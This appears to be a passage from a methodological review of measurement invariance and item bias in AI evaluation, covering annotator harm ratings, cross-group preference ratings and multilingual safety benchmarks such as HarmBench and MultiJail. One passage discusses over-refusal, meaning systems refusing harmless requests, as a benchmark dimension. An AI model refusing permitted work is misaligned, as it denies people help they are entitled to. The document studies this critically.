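This is the chance that a randomly picked unsafe item scores higher than a randomly picked safe item, with ties counted as failures.

When Mishra and colleagues applied these measures to the DIVE images, the group that appeared least responsive depended on the reference, even though the groups' ratings stayed the same. With the trained raters as the reference, Latinx and East Asian raters had the lowest monotonic precision area, though they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as others did. With the crowd as the reference, Black raters scored lowest on both measures.

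Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd may miss harms that a historically marginalised group perceives and that the written guidelines include. Rastogi and colleagues' results fit this account. They divided the agreement among members of each group by the group's agreement with everyone else, and Black raters had the highest ratio of the five ethnic groups, 1.12. Careless scale use would lower agreement within the group, so a shared view that differs from the majority's better explains the high ratio. Scoring a group by its agreement with the crowd therefore partly measures how conventional its judgements are.

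A low score on either measure can still come from how raters use the scale. When the researchers simulated raters moving many of their scores down the scale, the monotonic precision area barely changed, but the weighted recall area fell sharply because more unsafe items were tied with safe ones. They say a low monotonic precision area can come from response habits, such as using only the ends of the scale, or from a different perception of severity, and they recommend inspecting the items to find out which it is.

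### The objection to a common scale

Item response models estimate scale use and severity together, but Mishra and colleagues object that such models, including the graded response model, place everyone's perceptions on one latent scale. Real differences in viewpoint then appear only as misfit or residual error, which researchers tend to treat as noise.

The objection is fair against a model that gives everyone the same discrimination and thresholds. It is weaker against invariance-testing models, which let these parameters differ between groups and hold only the anchors equal. Rater models have also become more flexible. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* describes one family that allows for shifts in severity and different response styles, and another that also relaxes the assumption that raters are equally consistent. Researchers don't have to discard misfit either,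 since it is what an invariance test is meant to detect.

The objection is also in tension with Mishra and colleagues' own statement that true severity influences every rater's judgement *monotonically*, so a more severe item never seems milder to anyone. If that holds, all raters put the items in the same order, and a common scale exists. Their approach instead drops the assumption that each rater's curve has a particular shape. If groups order the items differently, as the change of reference suggests, a single severity scale is wrong for Mishra and colleagues' data model too, and researchers need several latent variables.

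The data show only how a rater's scores depend on severity, which combines the rater's perception with the rater's use of the scale. A uniform shift could already come from a difference in either one, and if $f_j$ is unrestricted, so could any other distortion, however irregular. An item response model can separate some of these distortions, given several questions and sound anchors.

Mishra and colleagues do offer an empirical argument. In a second dataset of 107,620 online comments, the discriminations from a graded response model correlated above .7 with weighted recall area but were almost unrelated to monotonic precision area (below .1). An analyst who looked only at discriminations would therefore miss groups like group B, whose middle scores carry no information. But in an item response model, this problem usually appears as thresholds in the wrong order, not as low discrimination.

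Researchers who use Rasch models to screen annotators can end up removing minority views. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that the Rasch tradition requires the data to fit the model, rather than adjusting the model to fit the data. Kennedy and colleagues used fit statistics to screen annotators for their hate speech scale, but a sincere annotator with unusual views can look much like a careless one on these statistics. Researchers who want to preserve minority views should check whether the annotators they plan to remove come disproportionately from one group.

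### When the target is the rater's own group

That hate speech scale also supported one of the earliest tests of whether annotators' severity depends on who they are and whom a comment attacks. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied 4,276 annotators who had rated comments about Black people and comments about White people. They fitted the many-facet Rasch model to each set of comments separately, holding the ten items' difficulties fixed so that both fits shared a scale. This gave each annotator two severity estimates, and the difference between them showed which set the annotator judged more strictly.

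For the median Black annotator, the odds of moving up a step on the rating scale were 1.42 times as high when a comment targeted Black people as when an equally hateful comment targeted White people. For the median White annotator, the ratio was 0.97. These ratios compare each annotator's ratings with their own other ratings, so a general tendency to be strict can't explain the difference. Liberals, women, and queer and non-religious annotators also tended to be more sensitive to comments about Black people.

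In a further analysis, Sachdeva and colleagues added a term for each of the 64 combinations of eight annotator identities and eight targets. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators were significantly more likely to see hateful features in comments about their own group. Latinx annotators were not, although the dataset had plenty of their ratings. Most terms for comments about other groups were small and not significant.

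This is direct evidence of differential rater functioning, a failure of invariance, but we can't tell from it which group is right. Black annotators may recognise insults that others miss, or they may apply a lower threshold for calling a comment about Black people hateful. Sachdeva and colleagues avoid the word "bias" for this reason, and propose that majority annotators be the ones to adjust. Their proposal depends on a judgement about whose perspective should count, which can't be derived from a statistical model.

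Like the original scale, the study assumes that the ten items work the same way for everyone. One of its examples suggests how this could be tested. Black annotators rated a racist insult as more disrespectful, insulting, humiliating and hateful than White annotators did, but the two groups agreed about how violent it was. The violence item may work differently from the others. More likely, the comment contained no violence, so both groups rated it low on that item and had little room to differ. Only an analysis of many comments could show which explanation is right.

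### Data that could support the full test

Unlike most harm datasets, the chatbot dataset DICES-990 includes many questions about the same reply. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 173 raters, 93 in India and 80 in the United States, answered 24 safety questions about each conversation they saw. The questions cover harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation and political references, and raters answered yes, no or unsure. Each of the 990 conversations has 60 to 70 sets of answers.

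Most analyses reduce these answers to one label, which counts a rater as calling a conversation unsafe if they said yes to *any* of the questions. This rule can turn small differences in scale use into large gaps between countries. Suppose raters in one country say yes to each question 1% of the time, and raters in another 2% of the time. If the answers were independent, the first group would call 21% of conversations unsafe and the second 38%. Real answers are correlated, which makes the effect smaller. Saakyan and colleagues used this overall label when they found 107 conversations that only Indian raters considered unsafe.

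With all 24 answers, researchers could run the three-step test. They would first have to decide how many latent variables the questions reflect. One variable for each broad category is a more plausible start than a single variable, because a reply that endorses a politician and a reply that explains how to hurt someone are both "unsafe" here but may have little else in common. The researchers would also need a term for each rater's severity, because each person rated many conversations.

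The test would be harder than the size of the dataset suggests. The file has 72,104 rows, but the comparison between countries depends on 173 people, and a method that treated the rows as independent would find differences everywhere. Some questions may have too few yes answers to estimate anything, in which case researchers would have to merge or drop those questions. They would also have to decide whether to treat "unsure" as a middle answer or a missing one, since the two countries may use it differently.

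Differences in how companies recruit and train raters could also be mistaken for differences between cultures. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), the first report on these conversations, measured how much pairs of raters from the same group differed in their answers. Indian raters differed from one another about twice as much as American raters did (.064 against .030), but raters from one of the two recruitment platforms also differed from one another about twice as much as raters from the other did (.063 against .031). A researcher testing invariance between the countries would therefore want to test it between the platforms as well.

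Some raters were also inconsistent over time. Nineteen raters repeated the task after four months, and 11 of them contradicted themselves at least ten times. Ten contradictions are few, since the average rater answered roughly 10,000 questions in each round, but one rater had 3,199. That much inconsistency weakens the correlations between questions, and if it is more common in one country, it can make the loadings there look lower.

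A companion dataset, DICES-350, avoids some of these problems. All 123 raters answered 16 questions about each of its 350 conversations, so researchers could test invariance between ethnic or age groups without gaps in the data. Comparing countries isn't possible, because all the raters were in the United States.

Nobody appears to have published an invariance test on either dataset. *GRASP* (2023) introduced the ratio of within-group to between-group agreement that Rastogi and colleagues later used. It analysed DICES-350, but first collapsed the 16 answers into one. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* kept all 24 answers separate, but used them only to measure how much raters differed. Both datasets are public, so the test needs no new ratings.

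## Preference ratings: does "helpful" mean the same to everyone?

Two people may rate the same reply differently for helpfulness because they want different things from a chatbot, or because they understand the word "helpful" differently. Ghafouri and colleagues add that the raters may have had no opinion, or may have made one up on the spot. Each of these explanations requires a different remedy.

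| Source of the disagreement | If the same person rates again | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion, but the task demands an answer | Scores jump around, even for a greeting | Exclude the ratings or give them less weight |
| An opinion built on the spot | Scores change with the wording, or with what the rater happens to notice | Ask the question differently and interpret the answers cautiously |
| A different reading of the criterion | Scores stay stable | Fix the rating form |
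| A real difference in values | Scores mostly stay stable | Keep the disagreement and use pluralistic methods |

The first two explanations have a long history in survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Psychologists later found that people may choose option A over option B but give B a higher number. Even within one group, people can therefore rank two replies differently depending on whether they rate each reply or choose between them.

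### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for cases where the same person scored similar material at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found such gaps in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and in 240 of 673 pairs (36%) in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. The median rater's own rate was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

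These rates overstate how often people contradict themselves. The researchers matched pairs by prompt, and the rater scored the same reply both times in only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs. In the others, the rater scored two different replies, so giving them different scores wasn't a contradiction. The PluriHarms figure uses seven pairs of requests, and the researchers judged that one request was worse than the other in four of them. Their detailed breakdown counts about 106 responses as consistent because the rater scored the worse request more than 15 points higher, but the 240 "inconsistencies" include those same responses.

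The stricter comparisons still found some large inconsistencies. One PRISM rater scored the same polite answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. PluriHarms included three pairs of requests that differed only in wording, and 16.7% of responses differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version.

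The researchers then classified 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the reply and the AI system were all identical. They attributed 25 to absent opinions, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to confusion or inattention, and one to a real but unsettled view. They based these classifications partly on whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they attributed all 18 contradictions about greetings and similar small talk to absent opinions.

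Inconsistent raters can also change pooled harm labels. For PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues measured each person's consistency by dividing the variance of their ratings within a category of harm by the variance expected if their ratings were grouped at random. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. According to the study, filtering out the inconsistent raters flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

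How the 18.6% was calculated is less clear. The researchers drew five raters at a time and compared their majority label with the majority label from all raters. The label changed for 17 prompts when they used only consistent raters, and for 11 when they used only inconsistent ones. The percentage may combine both comparisons, since the total of 28 is 18.6% of about 150 prompts, whereas 17 alone is 18.6% of about 91.

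It's also unclear whether the filter removes the right people. It favours raters whose scores vary little within a category, so someone who scores both a mild and a graphic request about animal cruelty at 90 would do better than someone who scores the mild one at 20 and the graphic one at 90. The rater with the more uniform scores may be drawing fewer distinctions. The filter probably didn't single out a demographic group, since race, gender, age, religion and politics explained almost none of the differences in consistency among the 97 raters in that analysis.

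These figures describe people who disagree with themselves, so they are not evidence about measurement invariance. Ghafouri and colleagues state that consistency checks cannot detect non-invariance, so raters with a steady but unusual reading of "helpful" would stay in the filtered data. The researchers estimate that repeating some items adds 5–10% to the cost of annotation. The package that includes DIF analysis and interviews, which could reveal different readings, adds at least 50%.

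### A property of the reply, or what the rater wants?

Suppose evaluators have dealt with the people who have no opinion and those who make one up when asked, and people in countries A and B still disagree. Whether their disagreement is a measurement error depends on what the evaluators wanted to measure.

Say everyone agrees that a reply deserves 4 out of 5 for information and 2 out of 5 for warmth. Raters in group $g$ combine the two into a helpfulness score:

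$$x_g = a_g \times \text{information} + b_g \times \text{warmth}$$

In country A the weights are .8 and .2, so the reply gets 3.6. In country B they are .2 and .8, so it gets 2.4.

If evaluators treat helpfulness as a property of the reply, namely how informative it is, the latent value is 4 in both countries. Raters in A and B then give different scores at the same latent value, which violates invariance. But if evaluators want to know how much each person wants such a reply, the latent value is the weighted sum, 3.6 in A and 2.4 in B. A person who wants a reply at level 2.4 gives it a 2.4 in either country, so invariance holds, and the gap of 1.2 is the difference the evaluators wanted to measure.

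No statistical test can distinguish between these interpretations, because the ratings would be the same under either one. Evaluators who want to measure a property should tighten the definition and train the raters until the gap disappears, but if they want to measure preferences, doing that would erase the differences they are trying to measure.

The choice also determines which extra questions they need. To measure informativeness, they could ask whether the reply is complete and whether it answers the question. To measure what people want, they could ask whether the rater would use the chatbot again or would have liked a different answer. Measuring preferences still requires invariance, because people in B may want a reply as much as people in A do but give it a lower rating.

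Evaluators can misread ratings if they ask people to judge a property and then treat the answers as preferences. Suppose a form asks which reply is more helpful and defines "helpful" as accurate and complete. Raters who follow that definition will set aside any preference for warmth. If a developer then trains a chatbot on the answers as a record of what each country wants, that preference will be missing from the data.

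### Younger and older people rank chatbots differently

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the HUMAINE project, in which 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 AI systems. Each participant picked a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous systems for at least three turns, and then chose a winner or declared a tie on four dimensions and overall. The researchers sampled 22 groups defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political affiliation.

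Rankings differed most by age. On average, a system's rank within an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons in the same age groups, it came second and tenth.

Some of this movement must be chance, because each group made only 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons and a typical system appeared in about 130 to 190 of them. But chance should affect ethnic and political groups about as much as age groups, and the rankings for ethnic and political groups moved half as far. General strictness can't explain the age gap either, since it affects both systems in a comparison equally.

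Age groups might rank systems differently because they discussed different topics. Participants chose what to talk about, so older people may have asked more about health and younger people more about technology. A system that is better on one topic would then rank differently by age even if everyone had the same tastes. Comparing age groups within each topic would help separate the effect of topic from that of taste.

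Age differences in how often people declare ties look more like differences in scale use. On the overall question, people aged 18 to 34 declared a tie 9.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for people aged 55 and over. On task performance and reasoning, the figures were 32% and 39%, but on communication style every age group was between 17% and 20%. Older people may see less difference between the systems' reasoning, or they may need a bigger difference before they name a winner. The statistical model uses the same tie parameter for all groups on each dimension, so it can account for older people's extra ties only by estimating that they see the systems as more alike. This could distort the estimated gaps between systems, though a greater readiness to declare ties wouldn't by itself reverse the systems' order.

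The dimensions came from a pilot in which 514 Americans rated AI systems on 30 aspects of their experience. The researchers had expected five dimensions but settled on four because some were impossible to tell apart. The estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning, for example, was 1.006, which is above the possible maximum of 1. The researchers ran the factor analysis on all 514 people together, which assumes that the same structure holds for everyone. If older people treat trustworthiness as part of doing the task well and younger people treat it as separate, a pooled analysis produces a compromise between the two structures.

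The main dataset is public, so researchers could estimate the weights in the equation above by predicting each person's overall winner from their choices on the four dimensions, separately for each age group. If communication style predicts the overall choice better among younger people, the age groups want different things. The dimension on trust, ethics and safety would contribute little, because 65% of comparisons on it were ties.

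### Fifteen thousand people choosing among four replies

Zhang and colleagues also measured what people want, in a survey before collecting their Community Alignment dataset. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, totaling 15,000 people. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts in a local language and chose among four replies. The researchers had written or edited three of these to express one side of a value dimension, the other side, and a balance between them. The fourth was the AI system Llama 3.3's default reply.

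Most of the prompts concerned the two dimensions of the Inglehart-Welzel map. On the traditional-secular dimension, a secular reply scored 1, a balanced one .5 and a traditional one 0, and each person's score was the average of their choices. In all five countries the scores clustered around "balanced", but a substantial number of people fell into each quadrant of the map. Nearly all of the 21 AI systems the researchers tested in English fell into the secular, self-expression quadrant, in a region that covered only 41% of the human scores.

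Here people are the objects of measurement and prompts are the items, so differences in taste don't violate invariance. But individual scores are noisy because each person saw only about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or roughly seven on each if the prompts were evenly split. If people had no preferences and picked among the three edited replies at random, their scores would still have a standard deviation of about .15 around the balanced point. Some of the apparent variety within countries may therefore come from people having no opinion, a problem Ghafouri and colleagues describe, and the 41% figure depends on the same scores.

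The choices can help separate values from noise. If values drive them, someone who picks the traditional reply to one prompt should be more likely to pick it for others. Loadings measure this tendency, and with an average of 3,000 people per country, researchers could compare them between countries. They could also look for prompts with DIF, such as one where a reply recommending a big family lunch might signal traditional values in one country and no particular values in another.

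### Do written definitions produce a common reading?

Defining "helpful" for raters is one way to stop them reading it differently. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, defined it for 1,095 participants, 563 in the United States and 525 in Germany (seven didn't say). Each person rated five replies to prompts about gender, from a pool of 1,761. They marked on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each reply was toxic, stereotypically biased, emotionally aware, sensitive and open, or helpful.

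Participants first read a definition of each dimension in English or German. Helpfulness, for example, meant how clear, complete and relevant the reply was. The study says the definitions ensured a consistent interpretation across cultural contexts, but it reports no test of this.

It does report how ratings varied between groups, using a separate regression for each dimension. The figures below are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, and asterisks mark statistically significant results.

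| Dimension | Germany vs United States | Men vs women | Conservative vs liberal | Black vs White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | .93 | .82* | .94 | 1.02 |
| Stereotypical bias | .89 | .79* | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| Emotional awareness | 1.08 | 1.01 | 1.27* | 1.44* |
| Sensitivity and openness | .98 | 1.07 | 1.28* | 1.58* |
| Helpfulness | .86 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The .82 means that men's odds of agreeing that a reply was toxic were 18% lower than women's. If 40% of women agreed, about 35% of men would. Ali and colleagues describe this as men rating replies 18% less toxic, which makes the difference sound larger than it is.

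Country had no significant effect on any dimension. Americans and Germans may still have read the definitions differently, since a real difference between them and a difference in how they used the scale could have cancelled out. Separate regressions also can't test whether the dimensions relate to each other in the same way in both countries.

The other columns contain some indirect evidence that people did distinguish between the dimensions. If Black participants agreed more readily with any statement, all five of their odds ratios would be high, but only two are. Their higher ratings for emotional awareness and sensitivity didn't clearly carry over to helpfulness, whose definition doesn't mention emotions. One would expect this if participants followed the definitions, though it isn't evidence about Germans and Americans in particular.

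A multi-group factor model with the five dimensions as items could test the common reading directly. A reasonable starting structure has two correlated latent variables, offensiveness (toxicity and bias) and supportiveness (emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness). With two countries, the configural step has 8 degrees of freedom, and the metric and scalar steps add 3 each. Emotional awareness would be a better reference item for supportiveness than helpfulness, whose invariance is in doubt.

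Suppose supportiveness has a variance of 1 in both countries, and the loadings of emotional awareness and sensitivity are 1 and .9 in both. Helpfulness has a loading of .8 in the United States but only .3 in Germany, because Americans count emotional support as part of being helpful and Germans mostly don't. The model then predicts these covariances:

| Pair of dimensions | United States | Germany |
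|---|---|---|
| Emotional awareness and sensitivity | .90 | .90 |
| Emotional awareness and helpfulness | .80 | .30 |
| Sensitivity and helpfulness | .72 | .27 |

No single set of loadings can reproduce both columns, so the metric step would fail on helpfulness. If the loadings matched but Germans rated helpfulness lower at the same level of supportiveness, the scalar step would fail instead.

The existing items could show that ratings of "helpful" depend less on warmth in Germany, but not what they depend on instead. To find out, researchers would need to add two or three questions about the information in the reply, such as whether it is accurate and complete. They could then let helpfulness load on both information and supportiveness, and compare the two loadings between countries.

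The analysis would have to handle some features of Ali and colleagues' data. Each person rated five replies, so the model needs a term for people who agree with everything. Without it, all the dimensions would look more closely related than they are. The researchers also screened out participants who gave the same rating on all five dimensions. If that habit was more common in one country, the screening could change the loadings there. A translation program produced the German replies and a native speaker checked them, so some differences could come from the text and not the raters.

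Researchers could test the definitions more directly by showing them to a random half of the participants in each country and giving the other half only the words "helpful", "toxic" and so on. If the definitions work, the two countries' loadings should be closer together among the people who read them.

Developers have a practical reason to find out, because group differences in ratings carry over into training. Ali and colleagues trained seven language models on ratings from different groups and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Training on liberals' ratings produced more emotionally aware replies than training on conservatives' ratings (a difference of .049), as did training on White participants' ratings compared with Black participants' (.046). Yet conservative and Black participants had rated the original replies higher for emotional awareness. They may have had a lower standard for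 calling a reply emotionally aware, so that their ratings rewarded less emotionally aware replies, or they may have recognised emotional awareness that GPT-4o-mini did not. Training would pass on the difference in either case.

In the same experiments, keeping every rating reduced toxicity more than training on the majority's verdict (.242 against .158). Averaging the ratings, which also removes the disagreement, did nearly as well as keeping them all (.229). Ali and colleagues take the improvement over the majority verdict as a sign that disagreement carries useful information, but much of the benefit may come from keeping the strength of people's judgements.

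### A case where groups gave similar answers

Not every study finds that groups want different things. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 550 people, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, to choose between two courses of action in everyday dilemmas. In one, a manager who fears layoffs must decide whether to admit it to the team. Ten people judged each of 2,262 scenarios, and the researchers calculated how often each group chose the action that expressed a particular trait.

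| Trait | England | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | .49 | .49 | .46 |
| Emotion regulation | .50 | .46 | .48 |
| Empathy | .42 | .42 | .42 |
| Impulsiveness | .43 | .41 | .43 |

Men and women were within 2 percentage points of each other on every trait. The largest gap between age groups was on empathy, where people aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time and those aged 45 to 54 chose it 41% of the time.

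Despite these similar averages, the groups could disagree about particular dilemmas. If one group favoured assertiveness at work and deference at home, and another favoured the reverse, both could average .49. Taubenfeld and colleagues also had few raters from outside the two main countries, and they recommend repeating the study with a broader pool. A DIF analysis would show whether the groups also respond similarly to each scenario.

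The result is compatible with HUMAINE's age differences, even though both studies drew mainly on the same two countries. People can agree about whether to confront a colleague and still disagree about which chatbot they would rather ask. The task may also have made agreement easier, since "confront the colleague" and "let it go" are much less ambiguous than "helpful".

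## Safety benchmarks across languages and model developers

The same AI system can get different safety scores in different languages. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gave 14 systems 670 safety prompts in each of four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 both in English and overall. The other twelve averaged .03 lower across all four languages than in English alone, which implies a gap of about .04 between English and the other three languages. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, that gap was about .16.

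*AfriGuard* (2026) reports that AI systems refused unsafe prompts in ten African languages less often than English translations of the same prompts. The size of that gap depends partly on the tool used to detect refusals. The study's own detector found more refusals in the African languages than a baseline detector did, perhaps because it could process longer texts without cutting them off.

A gap between languages can therefore come from the scorer as well as from the system or the translation. A DIF analysis can narrow down the cause by checking whether scores on particular prompts shift more than scores on the rest.

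### Mathematics and general knowledge in translation

Dhar and colleagues did this for two capability benchmarks: Multilingual GSM (MGSM), a set of arithmetic problems, and Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They first fitted a separate IRT model in each language and checked whether the questions ranked in the same order across languages. Kendall's W measures this agreement. It is 1 if the rankings are identical. If they are unrelated, it averages 1 divided by the number of languages, which is .09 for MGSM's eleven.

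On MGSM, W was .54 for difficulty but only .19 for discrimination. These values correspond to an average correlation between pairs of languages of about .50 for difficulty and .10 for discrimination. The six subject areas of Global MMLU gave similar results, with W between .51 and .66 for difficulty and between .13 and .32 for discrimination.

Noise explains only part of the difference between languages in the discrimination estimates. Within a single language, estimates from two random halves of the systems correlated at .61. A problem that separates strong systems from weak ones in one language often doesn't in another. In factor-model terms, the loadings differ, so metric invariance is doubtful.

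To test individual questions, Dhar and colleagues compared each language with English, using the questions with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors (63 on MGSM). They counted a difference in difficulty on any of the other 187 MGSM questions as differential item functioning (DIF) if it was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested questions with DIF, average | 48% | 32% |
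| Language with the least DIF | 34% | 21% (Spanish) |
| Language with the most DIF | 63% (Swahili and Telugu) | 69% (Swahili) |
| Average shift in difficulty | 1.14 logits | 1.50 logits |

For a system whose ability matches a question's difficulty, the average shift changes its chance of answering correctly by about 22 percentage points.

The percentages exclude the anchors. If no anchor has DIF, the 48% on MGSM falls to 36% of the whole benchmark. And since stable ranks don't guarantee stable difficulties, the results only show how the difficulty of questions changed relative to one another.

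Some questions may also have been flagged only because the Rasch model that Dhar and colleagues used for this test gives every question the same discrimination. Suppose most questions have a discrimination of 1, but one has a discrimination of .5 and a difficulty of 0 in both English and Swahili. Systems with a latent value of 2 in English pass it 73% of the time. If the same systems drop to −1 in Swahili, they pass it 38% of the time. A Rasch model can reproduce those rates only with a difficulty of 1 in English and −.5 in Swahili, a shift of 1.5 logits for a question that works identically in both languages. This error grows with the gap in ability between the languages, so it may contribute to the high rates of flagged questions in Swahili and Telugu.

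Dhar and colleagues found that difficulty ranks agree more across languages for science questions than for others, and conclude that science questions are less affected by translation. But in their DIF results, science, technology, engineering and mathematics had the highest DIF rate of the six subject areas (45%), and humanities had the lowest (24%). The two measures can differ because a question's difficulty can change a lot without changing its rank if the questions around it are far apart in difficulty.

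All of the systems had fewer than 20 billion parameters, far below the size of frontier systems. The rates might also be quite different for refusals.

### Harmful requests in ten languages

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, carried out the closest equivalent for safety. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in English and nine other languages. They gave each version ten times to 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek systems, and GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million replies. Their statistical model gives the chance that system $j$ replies safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$:

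$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\big]\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's safety in English, and $\delta$ is how much safer or less safe it is in language $L$. The prompt has a difficulty of $\beta$ in English. The language makes all prompts harder by $\gamma$, and this particular prompt harder by a further $\tau$, which is the DIF. The researchers chose 40 anchor prompts that seemed to work similarly across languages, and set up the model to keep the anchors' $\tau$ close to zero and shrink most of the others.

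If $\gamma$ and every system's $\delta$ in Swahili rise by .5, the predictions stay the same, so the data can't show whether the systems are generally less safe in Swahili or the Swahili prompts are generally harder to refuse. The same ambiguity arises when a population rates everything more strictly. The model also gives each prompt a single discrimination $\alpha$ for all languages, though Dhar and colleagues found this parameter to be the least stable.

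The model can still identify prompts that stand out within a language. In Javanese, 44% of non-anchor prompts had a $\tau$ larger than the language's overall effect, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17–27% in the other seven languages. These figures don't come from a significance test, so they aren't comparable with Dhar and colleagues' percentages. Prompts about theft and weapons tended to shift more than prompts about discrimination.

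The effect of language also differed between developers. GPT and Claude systems were generally safer in English than in other languages, while Grok and DeepSeek systems were generally less safe in English. Grok systems replied unsafely to 22% of the prompts in English and 12% in Bengali. Failure to understand the request explains little of this gap, since it occurred in only 2.2% of the Grok replies checked in an audit. Grok would therefore look worse relative to GPT on an English-only benchmark than on a Bengali-only one.

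### Does a safety benchmark measure one thing?

All of these analyses assume that a single latent variable underlies the answers. Stewart and colleagues tested this assumption on HarmBench, using published results for 81 systems on 398 prompts. The prompts consist of 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests embedded in a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Three similar datasets on the same leaderboard were too easy for this analysis, because the systems passed 92–94% of their prompts, compared with 67% on HarmBench.

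The researchers hid a fifth of the results, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and used log loss to measure how well each model predicted the hidden ones. Log loss is lower when a model gives the hidden results a higher probability. The last column converts log loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave those results.

| Statistical model | Latent variables | Log loss | Probability given to the actual result |
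|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 1 | .330 | 72% |
| Two-parameter | 1 | .470 | 63% |
| Three-parameter | 1 | .322 | 72% |
| Rasch, by type of prompt | 3 | .263 | 77% |
| Two-parameter, by type of prompt | 3 | .258 | 77% |
| Two-parameter, by harm domain | 7 | .255 | 77% |

The second row looks wrong. The Rasch model is a special case of the two-parameter model, so the two-parameter model should fit the visible results at least as well, but it fits them much worse. The fitting method may be the cause. Stewart and colleagues used variational inference in the py-irt software package, and Dhar and colleagues found that this method pushed discriminations towards zero in their own data. The comparison between the two Rasch models avoids this problem because neither has discriminations to estimate, and it still favours three latent variables over one.

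Copyright accounts for much of the difference. Systems that refused direct requests also tended to refuse embedded ones (the two latent variables correlated at .79), but the correlations with copyright were only .45 and .60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright results depend mostly on what a system memorised in training and less on whether it classifies a request as harmful. When they removed the copyright prompts, separating direct from embedded requests still reduced the prediction error, but only from .293 to .278.

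In Zhang and colleagues' factor analysis of MultiJail, by contrast, the first dimension was 7.4 times as strong as the second, well above the ratio of 3 they required. On XSafety, another multilingual benchmark, the ratio was 3.3, which they call borderline. The choice of systems to test could also affect these ratios. Some Grok configurations failed far more often than anything else in the pool, and a group that does worse on nearly every prompt produces a strong first dimension by itself.

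Safety benchmarks with the same label may not measure the same construct. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 systems on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "refusal" or "bias", often ranked the systems differently. The way benchmarks scored answers predicted whether their rankings agreed better than the concept they were meant to measure did. Systems that did well on refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on benchmarks for *over-refusal*, which penalise systems for refusing harmless requests. Adding the two scores could therefore give a very cautious system and a very permissive one the same total.

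### How extra dimensions can look like developer bias

Suppose a benchmark has 300 dangerous requests and 100 copyright prompts. Developer A's systems pass 90% of the dangerous requests and 50% of the copyright prompts, and developer B's systems pass 80% of each. Every system scores 320 out of 400, so a DIF test that matches systems on total score treats them as equally good. The dangerous requests then appear to favour A, with an odds ratio of 2.25, and the copyright prompts appear to favour B, with an odds ratio of 4. Every prompt appears biased, although none behaves unusually for its type, because the developers have different strengths and the total score combines them into one number.

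HarmBench shows a similar pattern. Stewart and colleagues counted the prompts with DIF between OpenAI and Anthropic systems, using a strict cutoff corrected for the number of prompts tested.

| Systems matched on | Mantel-Haenszel | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| One score for all prompts | 13 | 17 |
| A score for the same type of prompt | 1 | 2 |
| A score for the same harm domain | 2 | 5 |

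Most of the flags in the first row disappear once the systems are matched on a narrower score. An analyst who stopped at that row might conclude that 13 prompts were unfair to one of the developers, so researchers need to test the structure before they test items for bias. In the last row, four of the five remaining logistic flags and both Mantel-Haenszel flags concern cybercrime.

Some DIF remains, though. Under a looser cutoff that about 20 of the 398 prompts (5%) should exceed by chance, the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 94 prompts when it matched systems on a single score and 50 when it matched them by type of prompt. The excess came from direct and embedded requests, while copyright prompts were flagged at close to the chance rate.

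Matching on a narrower score can also hide real differences. If one developer trained its systems to be especially careful about cybercrime, those systems would do better on every cybercrime prompt, and matching on the cybercrime score would remove that advantage from the comparison. The fall from 13 flags to one or two is therefore consistent with a benchmark that mixes several constructs, but it doesn't show that the developers' systems behave alike.

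Closed systems passed 78% of the prompts and open systems passed 51%, but the strict test flagged no prompts, even with a single score.

### Few systems, many of them related

Exam designers can test a question on thousands of people, but Stewart and colleagues had only 21 OpenAI systems and 11 Anthropic systems. Dividing the systems into three bands leaves an average of seven OpenAI systems and fewer than four Anthropic systems in each, so a single Anthropic system can change its group's pass rate by 25 percentage points or more.

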